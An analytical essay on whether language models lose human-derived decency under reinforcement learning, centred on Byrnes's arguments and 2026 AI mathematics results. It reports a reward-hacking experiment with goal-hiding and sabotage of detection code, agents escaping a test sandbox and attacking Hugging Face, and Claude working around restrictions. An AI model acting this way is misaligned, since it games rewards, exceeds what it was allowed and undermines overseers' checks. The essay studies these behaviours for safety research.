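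The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its behaviour also worsened on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It reasoned about hiding its real goals and cooperated with people who had harmful aims. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

The training rewarded cheating but not sabotage. If reinforcement learning adjusted each behaviour separately, as the formula assumes, sabotage would have stayed as likely as before relative to other unrewarded behaviour. It increased because the network had learned from human text that cheating goes with other kinds of bad conduct, much as GPT-4o connected insecure code with admiring dictators. So the formula can underestimate the damage done by rewarding one narrow vice.

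MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried ordinary RLHF as a remedy. The model behaved well in conversations like those in the RLHF training, but it stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent. You would expect this from Byrnes's charts, since the reward removed the bad behaviour that people could see in conversation and left other behaviour in place.

Another remedy, a form of inoculation prompting, worked much better. The researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Permission changed what cheating implied about the assistant, as it did when a user had asked for flawed code.

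This somewhat supports the hope that developers can improve Byrnes's exchange rate, because one sentence removed most of the wider damage without reducing the reward. But the remedy only weakens the connection between cheating and general malice; it doesn't stop the cheating. It also probably depends on the model still interpreting behaviour in a human way. Much longer reinforcement learning might weaken the associations the model learned from human text, along with everything else.

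The experiment also can't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers told the model about the tricks and picked tasks where they would work. The benefits of Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs survived later reinforcement learning, which is some evidence against erosion. But that training rewarded harmlessness, which pushed in the same direction as the stories, so a fairer test would reward only results.

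### What went wrong in 2026?

Two reports from 2026 describe agents that, outside any arranged experiment, did things nobody had asked for. In August, METR published an investigation of the OpenAI agents that had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate. METR thought their main motive was to find out how the test was scored.

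*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October, describes cases where Claude took actions on real websites that its users hadn't intended, usually because it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal.

One explanation, from Byrnes's theory, is that reinforcement learning has turned these models into ruthless planners. The Hugging Face attack fits this fairly well. Reinforcement learning rewards agents for scoring well, and these agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test to learn how they would be scored. But some details are odd for a ruthless planner. One agent objected to doing real harm, then gave way when another urged it on. An agent with no concern for others would have had little reason to object, unless it was only reproducing the sort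 of thing people write.

A more benign possibility is that the agents had learned to keep going. In many RLVR tasks, a model that stops and reports that it can't proceed earns nothing, the same as one that fails. Suppose success earns one point, a restriction blocks the obvious route, and a workaround succeeds one time in ten. Trying the workaround earns 0.1 points on average and stopping earns zero, so training favours the workaround even if the model isn't trying to deceive anybody. Most of the Claude incidents look like this. This problem should be easier to fix than deception, because supervisors can usually see when a model has ignored a restriction. If they gave 0.2 points for an honest report that the model was blocked, stopping would earn more on average than trying the workaround.

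The agents may also have been copying people. Programmers under pressure skip safety checks and borrow passwords, and they write about it online. A group of people may talk a doubtful member into something none of them would have done alone. Copying could explain where an agent got the idea of a shortcut, and perhaps why an agent that objected gave in so quickly. It less convincingly explains how often the agents took such shortcuts. Few people would break into another company's servers to find out how an exam was marked, and it would be surprising if hundreds in one group did.

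These explanations can all be partly right. In the formula, the old probability p of a shortcut comes from human text, and the factor that multiplies it comes from the reward. A habit that is rare and fairly harmless in people can become common in a model if it keeps earning reward. On the published evidence, over-persistence seems the best description of most of Claude's actions, while the attack on Hugging Face comes closer to the goal pursuit that Byrnes fears. Neither report shows that a model had been waiting for a chance to betray anyone, which is what the red slice in Byrnes's charts represents.

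Developers could learn more by testing the same model on the same scenarios at several points in its training. If a copy saved before RLVR took the forbidden shortcut about as often as the finished model, the model more likely learned the behavior from people. If the rate rose only during RLVR, the reward would be the more likely source. Developers could also vary whether the agents had reason to think they were being watched and whether stopping would lose them points. An agent that was merely over-persistent should stop once stopping was rewarded, and should behave much the same whether or not it expected to be watched.

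## Can a system go far beyond human knowledge and keep what it took from people?

If language models get their decency from human text, a model that goes far beyond the knowledge in that text might lose that decency. Byrnes presents this as a dilemma in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026).

Byrnes thinks any AI that reaches superintelligence will get there by searching for whatever achieves a goal, the kind of planning he expects to make an agent ruthless. If language models always get their abilities mainly from imitation, he thinks they will never get far beyond what people have written, and superintelligence will come from some other kind of AI. He thinks developers could push language models far beyond human text only by giving them a full-strength search of this kind. He considers a new kind of AI the likelier route but says it hardly matters for his conclusion.

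Byrnes cites human history as evidence that such a search can go so far. People have had roughly the same brains since the Ice Age, and nobody gave them training data about science or industry, yet they invented both. The imaginary optimist in his essay objects that even the best human experts go only one small step beyond what they learned, and that language models can do that too. Byrnes answers that the human steps add up over centuries.

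One reader asked Byrnes how he knew that imitation and goal-directed search were the only options. Another suggested that people also learn a lot from being surprised, which is neither copying nor pursuing a goal. Byrnes agreed that surprise corrects people's beliefs, but said they don't learn from it what to do in an unfamiliar field. This is a fair answer for a brain, which keeps its predictions separate from its choices, but it is less clear that it holds for a language model, whose predictions are its actions.

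### Can a model learn how to learn by watching?

A model might escape the dilemma if it could imitate how people make discoveries, as well as what they already know. In March 2026, Byrnes argued that this won't work, focusing on continual learning, the lasting, cumulative learning that people do over weeks and years.

Suppose a program learns the video game Breakout by reinforcement learning, starting with random weights and improving over a million rounds of practice. A second network watches this training and learns to predict the program's next move. Developers then freeze the second network's weights, as companies usually do when they release a chatbot, and let it play on its own. Byrnes accepts that this network may have learned to play well, but he doesn't think it will keep improving for another ten million moves and discover strategies it never saw in training, as the first program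 might.

The real learner improves by changing its weights, but the imitator's weights are fixed. To keep up, the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes in a different network, using only its own temporary activity. Byrnes says an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by searching every possible program until it found the learning program. Training a real network can only produce the fixed calculation that best approximates the learner.

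Byrnes gives an example about a person in the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. In his example, a model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate how Joe changed during the month. A model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people learning category theory would learn the subject and the usual beginners' mistakes. Byrnes doesn't think it would learn a general way of making sense of new material that it could use to invent a field of its own.

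Readers pointed Byrnes to research in which networks imitate the whole learning history of a reinforcement learning agent. One reader first thought a graph showed the imitator overtaking its teacher, but later agreed with Byrnes that it didn't. Byrnes suggested a better test would be to end the training record before the teacher reaches its best play and see whether the imitator keeps improving.

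In a similar small-scale test, another reader trained a network with a running memory to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the network went on learning successfully up to step 100. It seems to have acquired a learning rule by imitation. But the rule is very simple, needing little more than a count and an average for each machine, whereas Byrnes's claim concerns learning that can fill billions of weights.

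### The model that never saw linear algebra

Byrnes often uses a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. In it, developers remove every trace of the subject from a model's training text, then put linear algebra textbooks into its prompt and ask it to work out something that isn't in the books. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail.

His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector, for example, is a vector that a particular matrix multiplies by a number. To understand that, you need to know first what a matrix is and then how it acts on a vector. A language model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, and its early layers have to process the textbook without using the later layers' results. A human student would also be lost on the first day, but her brain would change as she studied, and after some weeks she would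 understand the same page.

One reader replied that a model doesn't have to understand everything at once, because it can write down what it has worked out and read it back. For example, a network with 100 layers can do about 100 steps in a row for each token, so it can do up to a million if it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The reader thought reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write explanations that suited it, and to try another when one didn't help.

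Each token is a bottleneck, though. One chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the layers that chose it worked with thousands of numbers. The model does keep some of its earlier internal results, but a layer can use only those from the layers below it. Byrnes's main answer was that a model's notes are like more pages of a textbook, so if no textbook could explain eigenvectors to a newcomer within 100 steps, the model's own notes couldn't either.

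A commenter on Byrnes's February essay suggested that competent adults in the same position, who forget everything after an hour but can leave themselves notes, might still invent things if they took notes obsessively enough. Byrnes imagined a line of people from a century before linear algebra, each working on it for an hour before being replaced by the next. He thought they would never invent it, however good their notes were, because getting used to the ideas takes longer than an hour.

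The thought experiment is persuasive about a single pass through a network, but less so about long reasoning. A person with one hour may spend most of it reading the notes, but a model can use all its notes for every token. Byrnes said in March that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment, so we don't know how far good notes can make up for fixed weights.

### A sealed box and a thousand years

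Notes might be enough for a month's work, but Byrnes is interested in much longer periods. He imagines putting millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world to live in, and asks whether after thousands of years they would have made the kind of progress humanity made over a similar time. He thinks this is impossible for language models as we know them. If they did make such progress, he expects they would have to keep changing their weights to absorb what they had discovered.

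Something would then have to determine which new ideas went into the weights. If the models kept whatever seemed right to them, Byrnes expects errors would pile up. Suppose each idea builds on the one before and is sound 95 per cent of the time. A chain of 20 ideas then has a 36 per cent chance of being sound throughout, and a chain of 100 has a 0.6 per cent chance. If a checker removes nine out of ten unsound ideas before the models build on them, the chances rise to 90 per cent for 20 ideas and 59 per cent for 100. So the box needs a reliable way to tell good ideas from bad ones, and Byrnes thinks it has to depend on whether the ideas achieve something.

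Developers have begun to update models from the models' own experience. Cursor uses reinforcement learning on its customers' coding sessions to update its model Composer, sometimes every five hours. In February 2026, Sakana AI described a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of weight changes for a language model, so that the model can use the document's contents without having it in the prompt.

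Another method is self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has more information. Suppose a coding agent gives the right command a probability of 0.2, but would give it 0.9 if its input included the user's later complaint. Developers give the complaint to one copy of the model and train another copy, which doesn't receive the complaint, to match the first copy's predictions. The loss is the same as in the wallet stories, except that the informed copy's prediction replaces the share of honest finders. It falls from 1.47 to 0.325 nats as the second copy's probability for the right command rises from 0.2 to 0.9. In 2026, researchers used a version of this method to train agents built with the program OpenClaw on user feedback.

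Byrnes accepts that self-distillation is continual learning in his sense, since it changes the weights, but he doubts that a closed group of language models could use it to absorb useful new concepts of their own. When a reader pointed to a new system that seemed to make progress in mathematics this way, he replied that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, while people did mathematics for thousands of years without such a program.

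That reply shows only that the method needed outside help, not that it fails. The help matters because a user's complaint or a failed proof contains information that the model lacked. If the better-informed copy is given only the model's own outputs, self-distillation will train the model on confident mistakes as readily as on discoveries.

### Would a good character last?

Byrnes argues that whatever does the checking amounts to an objective. In his view, as the models learn more from that objective, pretraining influences them less, and they gradually lose the human decency it gave them.

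A commenter on the February essay was more hopeful and thought it more than 50 per cent likely that we would "just have nice AIs". Developers could continue character training, which teaches a model to behave like an honest and considerate assistant, throughout the process. The model could also check whether each update fitted its existing values, much as people interpret new experiences in the light of theirs. (The commenter was less confident about superintelligence.)

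Byrnes called the idea of continued character training interesting but doubted it would work, because he thinks it relies on what the model learned from human text. When people write that they are going to be honest, they usually are, so a model that starts by promising honesty tends to continue honestly. If everyone who made that promise had then lied, the same training would produce a model that lies. The further the weights move from their pretrained state, the less reason we have to expect a promise of honesty to lead to honest behavior.

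As a rough calculation, suppose each round of new learning replaces a tenth of whatever determines the model's conduct. If none of the new learning concerns character, the share that comes from people shrinks by a tenth each round. If a fifth of each round is character training, what happens to that share depends on whether the training keeps its full strength or, as Byrnes argues, weakens as the share shrinks.

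| Rounds of new learning | No character training | Character training at full strength | Character training that weakens with the human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 20% | 1.5% |

After 10 rounds, the two kinds of character training look much the same, so a short experiment might not show which one developers had. After 50 rounds, one has settled at 20 per cent and the other is almost at zero. Anthropic found that the benefits of its stories about admirable AIs survived later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging, but that finding covers only the early part of the table.

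Developers could try to keep the training at full strength by using a frozen copy of the original model as a judge. Byrnes thinks a model under strong pressure to score well with a fixed judge would learn to fool it. Under weak pressure, the model might eventually drift too far for the judge to correct it.

Another reply was that a good enough imitator of people would pursue goals the way people do. People set goals that fit their values, and they often notice when success has harmed something they care about. A researcher who could get a paper published by inventing data would usually feel bad about it, and that feeling affects what they learn from the experience. If a model has picked up this restraint from human text, it might apply the restraint as it learns, and so preserve it.

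This seems to be the best reply to the dilemma, because it denies that goal-directed search has to be ruthless. But on Byrnes's theory, the researcher has an advantage over the model, because human social drives are part of the reward function and keep producing guilt and pride however much the researcher learns. A model's restraint is in the same weights that its learning changes. The commenter who pressed this reply hardest was arguing partly on the optimists' behalf, and personally thought that language models with more reinforcement learning and better memory could probably make progress in the box, but that developers would likely make them ruthless by accident.

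### The mathematics of 2026

Byrnes wrote his February essay before AI systems solved most of the famous problems they solved in 2026. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the most in one year was four. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), he posted four pages of mathematics and a formal proof of 17 million lines in Lean.

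In August it was still reasonable to think that AI was strong in only some parts of mathematics. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, observed that models had found counterexamples for nearly all of the most famous problems they had solved, although they could also prove difficult statements. He added that if they were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would have led to far more results.

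In October, OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent solved special cases. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples. djbinder likewise found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

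A less famous problem shows more clearly how a model's reasoning can differ from people's. A set of whole numbers is called primitive if no number in it divides another, as with 6, 10 and 15. Adding up 1/(n ln n) for each number n in this set gives about 0.16. Paul Erdős proved in 1935 that this total stays below a fixed limit for every primitive set. In 1966, Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi asked whether the total can be noticeably more than 1 when all the numbers in the set are very large.

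OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a number theory problem with a proof that surprised a mathematician who had spent years on it. Everyone since Erdős had begun by turning the question into one about probability. The model instead used the von Mangoldt function, which gives ln p for any power of a prime p and zero for every other number. Adding up its values for all the divisors of a number gives that number's logarithm. For 12, the divisors 2 and 4 each contribute ln 2, and 3 contributes ln 3, which makes ln 12. Number theorists have used this function for more than a century, but they overlooked its use here because starting with probability seemed so natural.

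### Imitation, reinforcement learning or search?

The model learned the von Mangoldt function from people, but not the idea of using it on this problem. A system that only predicted what a mathematician would write next should have turned to probability, as mathematicians always had. Either the model had learned something more general about how proofs work, or training and long reasoning had made an unusual approach more likely, or both.

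The October results also contain a lot of human mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he has used several times, replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from a different field. He found this trick, and two papers based on it, in the model's solutions to two problems with no obvious connection. He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Guillen (2026) thinks mathematicians can take communal pride in such ideas. He cites a related breakthrough about fluids, for which Tristan Buckmaster gave considerable credit to two human colleagues, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

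Search clearly contributed to some results. In September, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve a famous problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. But according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the October results. Leech and colleagues estimate that each took about three hours and very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, or 2,000 to 40,000 pages of working at 500 tokens a page. An agent could try and abandon a great many ideas in that many pages, so the results may still require a long search even though they don't require many agents.

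It is harder to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed. Mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because Lean can check the proofs. But OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October proofs, and the results don't show how the model acquired its abilities.

Byrnes's position in February now looks hard to maintain in full, whatever mix of imitation, reinforcement learning and search produced the new proofs. If imitation explains them, it can go further than he thought. If reinforcement learning or search explains them, imitation accounts for less of what the best models can do than he claimed.

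He could reply that the proofs don't go far beyond human data, since they use concepts that people already had. In March he cited mathematicians' view that language models hadn't produced useful new conceptual frameworks. That argument is weaker now. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes of the "clever new ideas" in all 372 of the October papers, and adds in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that mathematicians who understood them could do all sorts of new things with them. Still, most of these results answer separate questions that people had posed. Progress inside the sealed box would require models to choose their own questions and build one new field on top of another.

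The proofs support optimism about AI systems' ability more than optimism about their character. They show that a system can go beyond human knowledge in a subject where a program can check the answer and a wrong answer hurts nobody. Chess is also such a subject, and Byrnes is happy to leave it to ruthless AIs. We can't learn from a proof whether the system that found it would treat people honestly. Running a company for ten years is different because no program like Lean can check business decisions, and an agent can often get better results by deceiving people.

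### Why Byrnes dropped the word "plateau"

In June 2026, Byrnes added a note to his 2023 essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, in which he had predicted that language models would stop improving before they could transform the world. He now regrets the word "plateau" but basically stands by the rest. He points out that each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before, yet no version is going to take over the world. Similarly, language models might keep getting better at some things but always be bad at others that matter more. That would be a plateau only in the sense that a chess program would never score above 50 per cent on a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

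In discussions that month, he said he counted reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as part of what "language model" now means, and that more of it wouldn't produce superintelligence either. He expected language models to remain worse than people at inventing a new kind of AI, and to help with that work roughly as good software tools do. He loosely guessed that the next kind was 5 to 25 years away, though it could come sooner or later. He also said language models might be able to take over the world without becoming superintelligent, but he thought it unlikely.

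The revised view is more careful, though harder to test, because success in any one subject can be attributed to a narrow talent, like skill at chess. But mathematics is a much broader talent than chess, and inventing a new kind of AI involves a good deal of it. The results since June make his forecast about AI research look less secure. If language models, which learned from people, help invent the next kind of AI, his dilemma could still hold, because the new system might itself learn mainly from reward.

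Researchers could test part of the dilemma by training a model on text with no linear algebra, then letting it develop the subject with a proof checker and regular updates to its weights. As it learned, they could test its honesty with situations such as finding a lost wallet or getting too much change from a cashier. If it reached eigenvectors and still returned the money when nobody was watching, Byrnes would have to explain why it couldn't keep learning and stay honest for longer. If its mathematics improved while its honesty declined, the optimists would need something stronger than current character training.
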